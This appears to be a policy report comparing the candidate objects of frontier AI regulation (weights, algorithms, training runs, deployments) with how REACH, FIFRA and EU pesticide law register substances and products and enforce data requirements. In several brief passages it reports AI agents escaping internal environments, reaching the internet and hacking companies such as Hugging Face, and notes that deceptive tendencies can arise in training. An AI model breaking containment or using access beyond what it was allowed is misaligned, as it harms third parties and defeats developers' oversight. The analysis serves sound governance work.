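# What frontier AI law should regulate: weights, algorithms, training runs or deployments

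## What does it mean to choose a regulated object?

"Frontier AI" commonly means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The European Union adopted an AI Act in 2024 that covers such models, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine statutes, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds broad agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. But the nine texts differ on which companies, models and harms they cover.

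A law's scope depends first on what it regulates. A legislature can attach duties to a model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned, to the algorithms behind it, to the training run that produces it, or to its deployment, meaning its use. It can also regulate the company that trains and deploys the model. The word "frontier" is also open to dispute. In an early summary of expert workshops on the subject, Toner and Fist distinguished the more usual sense, models at or beyond the current cutting edge, from a second sense, any model above some level of risk. A model stops being frontier in the first sense once better ones appear, but it remains frontier in the second sense however far it falls behind.

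### The four parts of a rule

Debates about AI law often conflate four things. The regulated object is the thing the law attaches duties to. The trigger is the measurable fact that brings a particular object under the law. The duty-holder is the person or company who must carry out the duty, and the duty is what the law requires them to do.

Road safety laws regulate different objects. In 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, the US federal government required belts in all new cars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents this history as a case of regulation that left the industry healthy. The object of the rule is the car, the trigger is that the car is new, and the manufacturer has the duty to fit belts. The object of a driving licence is the driver, who must pass a test before taking a car onto a public road. The object of a speed limit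 is the journey, and the limit binds the driver only on roads where it applies.

All three rules are meant to reduce deaths, but each leaves some dangers unaddressed. A drunk driver can still crash a well-built car, and a licensed driver can still speed. The rules also differ in how hard they are to enforce. An inspector can check seat belts at a handful of factories, while enforcing a speed limit takes police or cameras on the roads.

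A rule's trigger, the parties it binds and the duties it imposes can vary separately. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with very large models but placed duties on computing cluster operators and auditors as well as developers. Its successor, S.B. 53, places duties only on developers. Its trigger combines the compute used in a training run (more than 10^26 FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) with the company's annual revenue (at least $500 million). Some of its duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, concern the company's conduct rather than any particular model.

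The condition that triggers a law can be a poor guide to what the law regulates. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a statute that would apply to any developer with at least one model above a compute threshold. It would then govern everything risky that the developer does, including how it vets its staff, and not just its training runs.

The choice of trigger also determines when a duty can start. The California report groups possible thresholds into four types: facts about the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of development, which includes computation; properties of the model, such as its score on a test of hacking skill; and impact, such as the number of users. A developer can estimate computation before training begins, but it learns the test scores only once there is a model to test, and the number of users only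 after launch. A law cannot sensibly require a company to take care over training data if the company learns only after launch that the law applies to it.

Most triggers also stand in for something harder to measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. According to the paper, definitions that nest proxies this way are especially prone to drift away from their purpose.

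### The life of a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after launch. Algorithms, training runs, weights and deployments arise at different points in this process.

The algorithm comes first, before any model exists. An algorithm here is a method for building, training or running a model, such as the transformer, the network design behind most leading models. The method exists as code, notes and knowledge in researchers' heads, and it can be used for any number of later models.

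Developers then gather and clean data and begin the training run. In the first part, called pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training software adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. The weights exist in rough form from the start of the run, and developers save copies as they go because runs often fail midway and have to restart from an earlier point. A thief could therefore steal a partly trained model before the run ends.

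A law that regulates the "training run" has no obvious end date to use, because developers keep training a model after pre-training has produced the base model. This post-training changes the weights again. It can include fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original run. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large set of X-ray images. Post-training can also include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and they often fine-tune the model again after launch.

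Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads abilities quickly. It also complicates the choice of what to regulate, because the student has its own weights and the run that gave it the new abilities may be tiny.

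Deployment begins when someone puts the model to use, and the first user is normally the developer. This internal deployment can include writing code, running experiments or helping to train the next model. For most uses, a company combines the model with other software into a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat window, content filters and access to the web. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, rather than during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the same model does reliably better on many tasks when it uses more inference compute. A deployed system's capabilities therefore depend partly on how much the person running it is willing to spend, which nobody can determine by examining the weights.

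At release, the developer decides how much access to give. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the model. Outsiders can remove its safeguards more easily, run it without monitoring, fine-tune it, distil it or combine it with other models. Customers of a closed model have less freedom, but they too can build software around it that lets it plan and act as an agent.

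No one has a good account of where in this chain of changes an old model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is unworkable to treat every small adjustment to the weights as a new model, and they doubt that any looser test would track the changes that matter for risk. Agents make the boundaries even harder to draw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard stages for compatibility with existing rules, but concedes that agents blur them and that tests before deployment are a weak guide to how an agent will behave once it is running.

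### Where harm can begin

The harms that frontier laws aim to prevent become possible at different stages of a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups them as malicious use, malfunctions and the systemic effects of wide adoption. Theft should be added to these, because a stolen model or method may end up with people whom no rule can reach. Nearly all the frameworks in the CSIS comparison require security measures against it.

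Theft can happen earliest, because an algorithmic secret can be stolen before the developer has trained anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the case of a developer that guards a powerful secret badly, so that a foreign adversary steals it and trains strong models of its own. Weights can be stolen as soon as the first copy is saved.

Malfunction covers everything from false answers to loss of control, which the international report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, to arise during training, when they are hardest to detect. Damage to outsiders can follow well before a product launch. The international report, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents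 at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic that reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. People regained control, so these incidents do not meet the report's definition of loss of control, but they show that a model can injure third parties while it is still in the developer's hands.

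Only someone with access to a model can misuse it. An employee could do so during internal deployment, but the main danger starts at release, when criminals and hostile states can gain access. Both already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

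Harm from wide use comes last, because it depends on how many people use the system. It includes lost jobs, weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI, and the chance that one flaw in a system with hundreds of millions of users causes simultaneous failures across the economy. Such failures can happen even if the model itself is not especially dangerous.

A legal duty that begins at a model's public release begins after theft, malfunction and some misuse have become possible.

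### Coverage, evasion and administrative cost

The candidate objects can be compared using three tests. One is coverage of risk, meaning how much of the harm arises from the object and whether a duty attached to it takes effect early enough to prevent that harm. A rule on released products may cover nearly all the harm from wide use but almost none of the harm from theft.

Evasion means any way a risk stays outside the rule, whether by lawful avoidance or by breach. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist recall that many people and businesses responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. A developer could likewise plan or account for its training so that each model falls just below a threshold. Evasion is easiest where the regulated company alone decides whether it is in scope. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier New York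 rule on AI as a warning that such discretion can lead to widespread "null compliance". It therefore considers whether outsiders can check the figure used for any threshold.

Administrative costs fall on both the regulator and the regulated, because someone must measure the trigger, inspect, settle borderline cases and keep the definition current. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that unclear scope is also expensive, because cautious companies do more than the law requires, others mistakenly do too little and are punished, and the public pays for more enforcement and more lawsuits over what the rule covers. The paper illustrates the difficulty of keeping a definition current with US export controls on supercomputers, which in the 1990s defined them by how many operations per second they could theoretically perform. Officials kept raising the number as ordinary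 computers caught up, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete. For several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best".

No object is likely to do well on every test. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) trace the actors in AI from chip makers to end users and find that rules near the start of the chain are blunter. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone build a weapon or speed up work on a vaccine, and only the people close to the use can tell which. But there are far more of those people to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, few enough that one small agency could plausibly supervise them, whereas the businesses that use their models are spread across the whole economy.

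### The comparison with chemicals

Chemical law has faced a similar choice for decades, in statutes such as the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, and the US pesticide act, FIFRA. It too covers a great many products whose hazards are often unknown at launch, and the maker holds most of the data. US law defines a "new" industrial chemical as any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list. The comparison is weaker after the sale because, unlike a chemical, an AI agent pursues goals, anyone with the files can copy a model's weights, and fine-tuning alters them. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that continual learning, in which the weights keep changing during use, could make the idea of "the model" as a single artifact outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to a bank than to a drug,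 because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A state can also confine a pesticide to its own territory much more easily than it can confine software. Chemical law is thus better evidence on how to identify products, obtain data from their makers and limit their uses than on how to control something that keeps changing after approval.

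## What do chemical and pesticide laws register?

Chemical and pesticide laws differ in what they regulate. REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, registers substances such as methanol. FIFRA, the US pesticide law, registers a finished product together with its formula and label. Under EU pesticide law, the EU approves the active ingredient, and each member state then authorises products containing it for particular uses. All of these laws also need a rule for how much a product can change before it counts as a new one, and nobody has settled that question for AI models.

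### Substances under REACH

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market" that forbids companies to make or sell unregistered substances in the EU where registration is required. Manufacturers and importers must register a substance if they handle at least one tonne of it a year. This duty applies whether or not the substance is hazardous, according to the *Guidance on registration* (2021) from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which receives the registrations. Tonnage serves as a rough proxy for exposure, since people are more likely to come into contact with a chemical that companies sell in bulk.

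Each company counts its own tonnes. A parent and its subsidiaries are separate legal entities and register separately, but a branch office counts as part of its head office. Two subsidiaries making 0.9 tonnes each would therefore not have to register, while a single company making 1.8 tonnes would. Under the 2016 version of the regulation's *Definitions*, companies that have made or imported an older substance for three consecutive years use the average of the previous three calendar years, so one year of high volume may not put them above the threshold. A manufacturer outside the EU has no duty of its own, but it can appoint an "only representative" inside the EU to take over its importers' duties.

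In the EU, companies register individual substances rather than mixtures. A firm that buys registered substances in the EU and blends them into paint has nothing to register, but a firm that imports the same paint must register each substance in it that reaches one tonne a year. For finished objects such as toys, a company must register a substance only if the objects are meant to release it, as with a scent, and together contain more than a tonne of it a year.

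The amount of data grows with the tonnage:

| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company must add | Examples of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Basic data on physical properties, toxicity and environmental effects | Skin irritation, mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas |
| 10 or more | Further toxicity data and a chemical safety report | A 28-day study in rodents, short-term harm to fish |
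| 100 or more | Proposals for longer studies | A 90-day study, effects on unborn young |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for the most demanding studies | Effects on reproduction, in some cases cancer |

At 100 tonnes or more, a company submits proposals for the longer studies and ECHA examines them before anyone runs the tests, because REACH allows tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort. Companies can also fill gaps with computer models that predict toxicity from chemical structure, or with data on closely related substances. A company that grows into the next band must immediately tell ECHA what extra information it needs. In the lowest band, substances that were on the market before REACH need only data on their physical and chemical properties, unless they meet criteria that point to a likely hazard.

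The rest of the dossier identifies the company and the substance, describes how the company makes it, classifies its hazards and gives guidance on safe use. It contains summaries of studies rather than the full reports, which the company must own or have permission to cite. The company must also state which parts an experienced assessor has reviewed, but it chooses the assessor.

The dossier must cover all the company's "identified uses". A use qualifies if someone in the supply chain intends it, or if a direct customer has told the supplier about it in writing. At ten tonnes, the company must consider these uses in the chemical safety report. It first assesses the substance's dangers to health and the environment, physical dangers such as explosion, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. If it finds certain hazards, it must estimate exposure and judge the risk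 for every identified use, using exposure scenarios that describe the conditions of use and the measures that limit contact. It must apply suitable measures itself and recommend them to its customers.

Companies that make or import the same substance share a joint dossier. A lead registrant submits the hazard classification, study summaries and test proposals for everyone, and each company separately files its own identity and its uses of the substance. A company can submit its own data if sharing would cost too much or reveal commercial secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data, but it must explain why and stay in the joint registration. *REACH Regulation 2006*, by Tilling, Wilson and Farr, describes a March 2016 decision in which ECHA's Board of Appeal annulled a registration that the agency had granted to a company outside the joint one.

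Registration under REACH is closer to filing than to approval. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete and that the company has paid the fee, then issues a registration number. These checks guarantee little about the quality of the data. Under separate parts of REACH, the EU can require authorisation for the most dangerous substances or restrict particular uses of them.

### Products under FIFRA

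The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, the central section of FIFRA, bars anyone from selling an unregistered pesticide. An applicant sends the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the product's complete formula, its full label, every claim made for it and the directions for use. The applicant also asks the agency to classify the product for general use or for restricted use, which normally limits it to certified applicators. The EPA can demand a full description of the tests behind the claims.

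Unlike ECHA, the EPA must judge a product before it goes on sale. It must find that the composition supports the claims, that the label meets the legal requirements, and that the product will work without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". It must also find that the product will not generally cause such effects when used in line with common practice. The agency may choose not to assess whether the product works. It cannot refuse a pesticide because it is not needed, or favour one qualifying product over another.

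Since the label is part of the registration, a company needs an amendment to add a new use even if the product's formula stays the same. When an application involves a new active ingredient or a changed pattern of use, the EPA must publish a notice and allow 30 days for comment. Data requirements also vary with use. For minor uses, such as treating a crop that few farmers grow, the agency must consider how widely people will use the product and whether the cost of testing would deter companies. It can waive data requirements if it can still judge the added risk.

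The statute has lighter requirements for small changes. A maker of an antimicrobial product can add label information unrelated to killing pests, provided it notifies the EPA 60 days before sale and the agency does not object within 30 days. The EPA can also require more data on a pesticide already on sale. It notifies every registrant, and each has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to obtain the data. The agency can suspend the registration of any company that fails to do so.

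### Two decisions under EU pesticide law

A company that wants to sell a new weedkiller in the EU must first get approval for its active substance, the ingredient that kills the weeds. Under Regulation 1107/2009, one member state drafts the assessment, the European Food Safety Authority reviews it, and the European Commission decides after a vote by member states. The applicant must show that at least one product containing the substance is safe in at least one representative use. A first approval normally lasts up to ten years and can carry conditions, such as a minimum purity.

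The company then asks individual countries to authorise the product, meaning the active substance plus everything else in the formulation. An authorisation lists the crops or places where people may use the product. It can also set the maximum dose, the number of treatments a year and the gap between the last treatment and harvest. To avoid repeated work, the regulation divides the EU into three zones. One country assesses a product for its zone, and the other countries in the zone normally rely on that assessment. They can add conditions or, in some cases, refuse the product because of local circumstances.

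Under this arrangement, the costly study of the active substance is done in one place, and national authorities handle questions about soil, climate and farming. Under an AI law built the same way, regulators would review a base model once and then judge each deployment separately.

REACH treats the active substances in pesticides as already registered for that use, so companies do not have to register them twice. Its exemptions for food and medicine also cover only those uses of a chemical. In an example from ECHA, a manufacturer makes 100 tonnes of sulphuric acid and half of it goes into food, so only the other 50 tonnes need registration.

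### When are two things the same?

Under REACH, companies must know whether their substances are the same before they can register them together. ECHA's *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2023), which also covers the EU's labelling law, CLP, starts with composition. If one constituent makes up at least 80% of a substance by weight, the substance takes its name from that constituent and the rest counts as impurities. For example, a liquid with 91% m-xylene and 5% o-xylene is m-xylene. A liquid with 50% of one and 45% of the other is a different substance, a "reaction mass" of the two.

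Under these rules, laboratory-grade and industrial-grade versions of a chemical are the same substance, despite their different purity. Copper sulphate is also the same substance with or without water in its crystals. But sodium benzoate and potassium benzoate are different substances. Composition is sometimes not enough to identify a substance. Graphite and diamond are both carbon, so registrants have to tell them apart by crystal structure.

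Many substances, including petroleum products and plant extracts, have contents too variable or too poorly understood to list in full. Companies identify most of these by their source and the process that made them. A significant change in either is likely to create a new substance, so oils from different plants are different substances. Companies identify enzymes mainly by the reaction they cause. Two enzyme concentrates that cause the same reaction can count as one substance even if different microbes produced them, as long as their hazards do not differ significantly. A study for the European Commission classed more than 22% of the substances registered by January 2014 as complex, and most of those had unknown or variable composition.

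ECHA's thresholds are rules of thumb that companies can depart from if they justify it. In the guidance's example, a fragrance comes in three qualities, with the main ingredient at 80–85%, 65–75% and 50–60%. The manufacturer could file three registrations, or a single one covering the whole range on the grounds that all three have similar properties and uses and carry the same hazard label.

Companies in a joint registration agree on limits and record them in a substance identity profile. A newcomer whose product falls outside those limits must either persuade the others to widen the profile or register separately. The shared data have to represent everything within the limits, which discourages companies from setting them too broadly. According to slides from ECHA, these profiles can change over time. The speaker in an industry presentation on ECHA's website called sameness "a philosophical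 concept", because every substance differs a little from every other.

Comparisons under FIFRA are between whole products. An applicant can get a faster review if its pesticide is "identical or substantially similar" in both composition and labelling to a registered pesticide it names, or if the differences would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm. The default limit for this review is 90 days where no other timetable applies. The applicant still needs its own registration, and the same comparison can support a conditional one while some data are missing.

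EU pesticide law requires a check for "technical equivalence" when a new supplier makes an approved active substance, or when the existing supplier changes its process or factory. A member state compares the substance's purity and impurities with those of the approved version. A substance can therefore need a new check even if its name and intended composition have not changed.

AI models most resemble the complex substances in ECHA's guidance. Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, so a regulator would learn more from its "source and process", meaning the training data and the training run. By analogy with the enzyme rule, a regulator could compare models by what they do and how dangerous they are. FIFRA's test would suit a developer making a minor update, but only if the developer could measure whether the update had increased the risk.

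### Who pays for the tests?

Safety tests are expensive, and the second company to sell a chemical would benefit from the first company's results. Under the 2015 version of REACH's *Objectives and general rules* on data sharing, a newcomer must ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered the same substance. If someone registered it within the past 12 years, ECHA puts the companies in touch. The newcomer may not repeat tests on vertebrate animals and must request the existing results. For other tests, it can buy the data or produce its own.

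The earlier registrant and the newcomer must make every effort to agree on a fair share of the cost, and the newcomer pays only for data its own tonnage band requires. If talks fail, ECHA can let the newcomer use the data once it proves it has paid a share. The earlier registrant can pursue its claim in a national court. Anyone can use a study summary for registration starting 12 years after it was submitted.

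Under the European Union's rules, a newcomer that wants to rely on someone else's studies must show that its substance matches the tested one in degree of purity and the nature of its impurities, as well as in name. Two grades can therefore count as one substance even though tests on one are not automatically good evidence for the other.

FIFRA gives the first company more protection. For ten years after the EPA first registers a pesticide with a new active ingredient, no other applicant can rely on the original data without the company's written permission. The company gains one more year for every three minor uses it registers, up to three years. Other applicants can then rely on the data without permission, but they must offer to pay until 15 years after the company submitted the data. For example, if a company submitted its studies in 2010 and the EPA registered the product in 2012, its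 rivals would need permission until 2022 and would have to offer payment until 2025. After that, they could use the studies for free.

If the companies cannot agree on a price for the test data within 90 days, either can request binding arbitration. Courts can review the arbitrator's decision only for fraud or other misconduct. The EPA does not delay the newcomer's registration in the meantime. Someone who buys a registered pesticide to blend into a new product does not have to submit or pay for data on the purchased ingredient. EU pesticide law generally protects test data for ten years from a product's first authorisation in each country, and has separate rules to prevent repeated animal tests.

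These schemes work because different companies sell the same substance. Rival frontier models differ, so test results for one would rarely apply to another. But companies that build on the same base model could share the cost of testing it.

### Research, intermediates and polymers

Laboratory research on less than one tonne a year falls below REACH's threshold. For larger trials, such as a pilot plant, a company can get a five-year exemption by notifying ECHA of the substance, the estimated quantity and the customers taking part. It can normally start two weeks later. ECHA can require that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance, in reasonably controlled conditions, and that none of it reaches the public. It can also require the company to collect whatever is left at the end. ECHA can extend the exemption by up to five years, or ten for medicines and for substances that never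 go on the market. FIFRA's experimental use permits serve a similar purpose. The AI counterpart is a model that only the developer and named partners use for research, though nobody could be sure of collecting every copy afterwards.

An intermediate is a substance that a company makes to turn into another substance. If it never leaves the production equipment except for sampling, REACH does not apply. If the company removes and stores it, or sends it to another site, the European Union accepts a reduced dossier with existing data and a description of the safety measures. In return, the company must confirm that the substance is "rigorously contained by technical means during its whole lifecycle".

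The conditions for transported intermediates are more detailed. Only trained and authorised staff may handle them, workers must follow special procedures before opening the system for cleaning, and the site operator must document and supervise the work. Above 1,000 tonnes a year, the company must also supply the basic test data. If it cannot meet the containment conditions, it must submit the full dossier. The AI counterpart is internal deployment. Under the same terms, OpenAI would have lost the lighter treatment in July 2026, when its agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

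Polymers, which include most plastics, are large molecules built from repeating units called monomers. The September 2025 text of REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, still exempts polymers from registration. The European Chemicals Agency says this is because there are very many of them and regulators generally regard such large molecules as a low concern. The manufacturer or importer must instead register the monomers, unless a company further up the supply chain has already done so.

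This duty applies to a building block only if it makes up at least 2% of the polymer by weight and amounts to at least one tonne a year. If a company imports 100 tonnes of a plastic in a year and 3% of the weight is a building block that nobody has registered, the company must register those three tonnes. If the share is only 1%, the building block still reaches one tonne but is below the 2% limit, so the company doesn't have to register it. The AI counterpart is a model derived from a registered base model, but it can't be assumed to be of low concern, because fine-tuning can remove the base model's safeguards.

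## Did "no data, no market" rules produce the data?

Safety tests cost money and can produce unfavorable results, so companies have little reason to run them unless the law requires it. Article 5 of the European Union's REACH regulation, *No data, no market* (2006), gives them one by making registration a condition of sale. The underlying principle, set out in the regulation's first article, is that manufacturers, importers and users must themselves ensure that their substances do not harm people or the environment.

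The rule produced far more data than US law obtained for new chemicals. But many of the dossiers have gaps, and by the end of 2025 ECHA had checked fewer than a quarter of them for compliance.

### New chemicals in the United States

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that plans to make a new industrial chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days before production starts and describe the expected uses, volume and exposure as far as it knows them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in a 2005 review that companies must test a new chemical before notifying the EPA only if the agency has issued a rule requiring it. The EPA therefore has to write a rule before it can count on seeing test data, whereas under REACH the company has to supply data before it can sell.

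Few companies volunteered test data. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data and that most had no test data of any kind, according to a summary of the review by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005). The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, similarly reports that 67% of notices had no test data, 85% had no health data, and more than 95% had no data on harm to wildlife. Manufacturers replied that they must be ready to supply data if a chemical is toxic, persists in the environment and builds up in living things.

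The EPA filled the gap with computer models that predict a new chemical's toxicity from tests of chemicals with a similar structure. GAO warned in 2006 that the models were not always accurate, and that they work only if someone has already tested a similar chemical. A law that produces few tests therefore also leaves the models with less data to predict from.

Congress amended the act in 2016, and the EPA must now reach a decision on the risk of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. GAO found that the agency typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time in the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022.

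The 15% figure is not perfectly comparable with REACH, because an American company sends its notice before production, when it may not know whether the chemical will sell, while the REACH duty starts at one tonne a year. But timing alone cannot explain so wide a gap, since REACH requires basic toxicity data for a newly marketed substance even in its lowest tonnage band.

### What companies sent to ECHA

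By June 2019, a year after the last deadline for older chemicals, companies had registered more than 22,000 substances, according to the European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019). ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 13,978 new and updated registrations for the year, and 362 substances that companies registered for the first time.

ECHA checks dossiers for completeness mostly with software, and in 2025 staff also looked at 31% of them by hand. ECHA asked for changes 639 times. It accepted 13,600 dossiers and refused 151, either because data were missing or because the company had not paid. A complete dossier can still contain a badly run study or a weak argument for not running one.

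To find those faults, ECHA has to carry out a compliance check, in which its staff examine the content against the legal requirements. It did few of these in the first decade. ECHA's director of evaluation at the time, Ylä-Mononen (2018), in *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH*, gave these figures for 2008 to 2017:

| Tonnes a year | Registrations | Checks | Share checked | Checks that led to a draft decision |
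|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 18,408 | 1,350 | 7.3% | 69% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11,342 | 430 | 3.8% | 77% |
| 10 to 100 | 5,714 | 71 | 1.2% | 63% |
| 1 to 10 | 6,929 | 101 | 1.5% | 31% |

Across all four bands, 69% of checks led to a draft decision, which is the first step towards ordering a company to supply missing information.

In 2019 the Commission moved to raise the legal minimum from 5% of dossiers to 20%. By the end of 2023 ECHA had reached 21%, or about 15,000 registrations, according to the legal news site JD Supra. By the end of 2025 the total was 16,100, or 23.5%, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

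These percentages overstate the extent of the checking, because one check of a joint dossier can count towards several registrations. In 2025 ECHA made 214 checks (190 full and 24 of selected parts only), covering nearly 1,200 registrations for 196 substances. Ylä-Mononen counted each checked dossier once, so part of the rise from 4.6% in 2017 probably comes from a change in counting method. Even if every registration covered by a check is counted, ECHA would need more than 40 years at its 2025 pace to reach the rest, and it does not plan to do so. Under the 2019 action plan, ECHA was to screen all the dossiers from before the 2018 deadline and then check at least 30% of substances, starting with those above 100 tonnes.

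The number of different substances ECHA has checked is uncertain. National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) gives ECHA's total for 2009 to 2024 as 3,200. ChemRadar's article on the following year's notice gives 2,380 for 2009 to 2025. A running total cannot fall, so the two figures must count different things. The lower one may cover only substances registered before 2019 at more than 100 tonnes, a group ChemRadar mentions in the previous sentence, but neither article explains the difference. The totals for registrations are more consistent, but they rose by only about 500 in 2024, when ECHA checked almost 2,000 registrations, so it had probably checked many of them before.

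### How many dossiers fall short?

Published estimates of the share of faulty dossiers range from about a third to more than two thirds. Most of the spread comes from how the reviewers chose dossiers and what they counted.

ECHA's own checks give the highest figure, 69%, because ECHA screens registrations and checks those that seem likely to have gaps. The figure is therefore weak evidence about other registrations. The 208 final requests for data that ECHA sent in 2025 are an even worse guide. Their number is close to that year's 214 checks, but each request begins as a draft, and many of the 208 probably came from checks in earlier years.

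The best independent evidence comes from a German project that did not rely on ECHA to pick out suspect dossiers. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency (UBA) assessed more than 3,800 dossiers for substances made or imported at 100 tonnes a year or more. ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015) describes the first part, a quick screening in which reviewers went through 1,932 dossiers from 2010 by hand in five months, or about 90 a week. They looked at seven "endpoints", the properties that tests measure, such as harm to unborn young.

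Only one dossier met the requirements on every endpoint, according to *REACH Compliance*, a summary on the website of the German environment ministry (BMUV). The reviewers could not reach a firm conclusion on 42% of the dossiers, often because the company had used data from related substances or had argued that a test was unnecessary. Up to 58% therefore had at least one clear failure.

The project's results looked better after a longer analysis. The Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss non-profit, reported in 2018 that 31% of the chemicals made or imported at more than 1,000 tonnes a year were compliant, 32% were non-compliant, and the rest fell into neither group.

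Later results from the project count endpoints instead of dossiers. The Food Packaging Forum reported that, on average, 24% of the data for each endpoint were non-compliant, 45% were compliant and 31% were too complex to judge. In a further analysis of 500 dossiers, the section on harm to wildlife fell short in 46% of cases and the section on reproductive toxicity in 9%. The consultancy CIRS cautioned that such figures cannot be converted into a share of dossiers, because one dossier can fail on several endpoints. If each dossier had eight endpoints and each endpoint failed 24% of the time, the share of dossiers with at least one failure would be 24% if all the failures were in the same dossiers, but about 89% if the failures were independent.

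In 2019 the Commission said that a third of dossiers did not fully comply, based on its second review of REACH and other reports. This figure agrees with the longer German analysis and is a reasonable estimate of the clear failures at that time. The true share could be higher, because reviewers left so many dossiers undecided.

The faults Ylä-Mononen listed were badly justified reasons for skipping a test, poorly supported predictions from similar substances or computer models, and thin documentation. Under REACH, the company itself has to justify skipping a test or relying on a prediction instead. The German reviewers also often found that the company had tested a material that did not match the substance it registered, or had not followed the proper test guidelines.

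ECHA's review of 2021 to 2025 found that dossiers had since improved, but many substances still await full evaluation, according to the Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026). Certifico's *Report on the operation of REACH and CLP 2026* (2026), which carries ECHA's summary of the same review, adds that companies do not update their registrations promptly enough.

Britain has run its own version of REACH since 2021, but companies carried over their EU registrations under transitional arrangements, and most of the British dossiers still held little data at the end of 2025. The regulator, HSE, therefore limited its compliance checks to substances that companies had not registered in the EU before 2021. Its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* reports 13 completed checks, six of which led to draft decisions.

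### Missing data and missing registrations

Most companies supply the data once ECHA orders them to. By 2018 ECHA had closed 1,442 dossier evaluations, and in 1,235 of them (86%) the company had provided what the law required. The rate was lower in 2024, when ECHA followed up its requests on 241 substances and received the information in about 70% of cases.

ECHA passes the other cases to national authorities, which decide whether to take enforcement action. Ylä-Mononen counted 207 cases between 2012 and 2017 in which a company had sent either nothing or an unacceptable substitute for the data. The information was still missing in 69 of them, 53 of which dated from 2016 or 2017. National authorities seem to get results eventually, but a substance can stay on sale for years with data known to be missing from its file.

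Some companies never register at all. Inspectors across the European Economic Area carried out 2,603 checks on imports in a project coordinated by ECHA, and published the results in December 2025. About one in three of the substances they checked in imported mixtures had no registration, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). *Concerning REACH Violations* (2026), from the compliance firm 3E, puts the rate at 32% for mixtures and 7% for substances imported on their own. An importer of paint or glue has to know every ingredient to work out what it must register, and the inspectors advised importers to get laboratory reports or other proof before shipping.

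The inspectors chose which products to check, so the share of all imported mixtures in breach may not be a third. They also stopped almost all the illegal products they found at the border, or let them in only after the importer had fixed the problem. But nobody knows how many illegal products get through elsewhere. In a footnote to ECHA's 2025 report, its director explained that the agency has no inspectors in the member states and so cannot confirm that only registered substances are on the market.

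A planned revision of REACH would have made registrations expire and allowed authorities to revoke them. At present a registration has no end date, so a company that filed a poor dossier in 2010 can leave it alone until ECHA asks about it. With an expiry date, the company would have to submit up-to-date data or lose its right to sell. Revocation would extend "no data, no market" to companies that are already on the market. ECHA already cancels some registrations, and made 206 such decisions in 2025, but the examples in its annual report are companies that no longer exist, have stopped production or are under sanctions.

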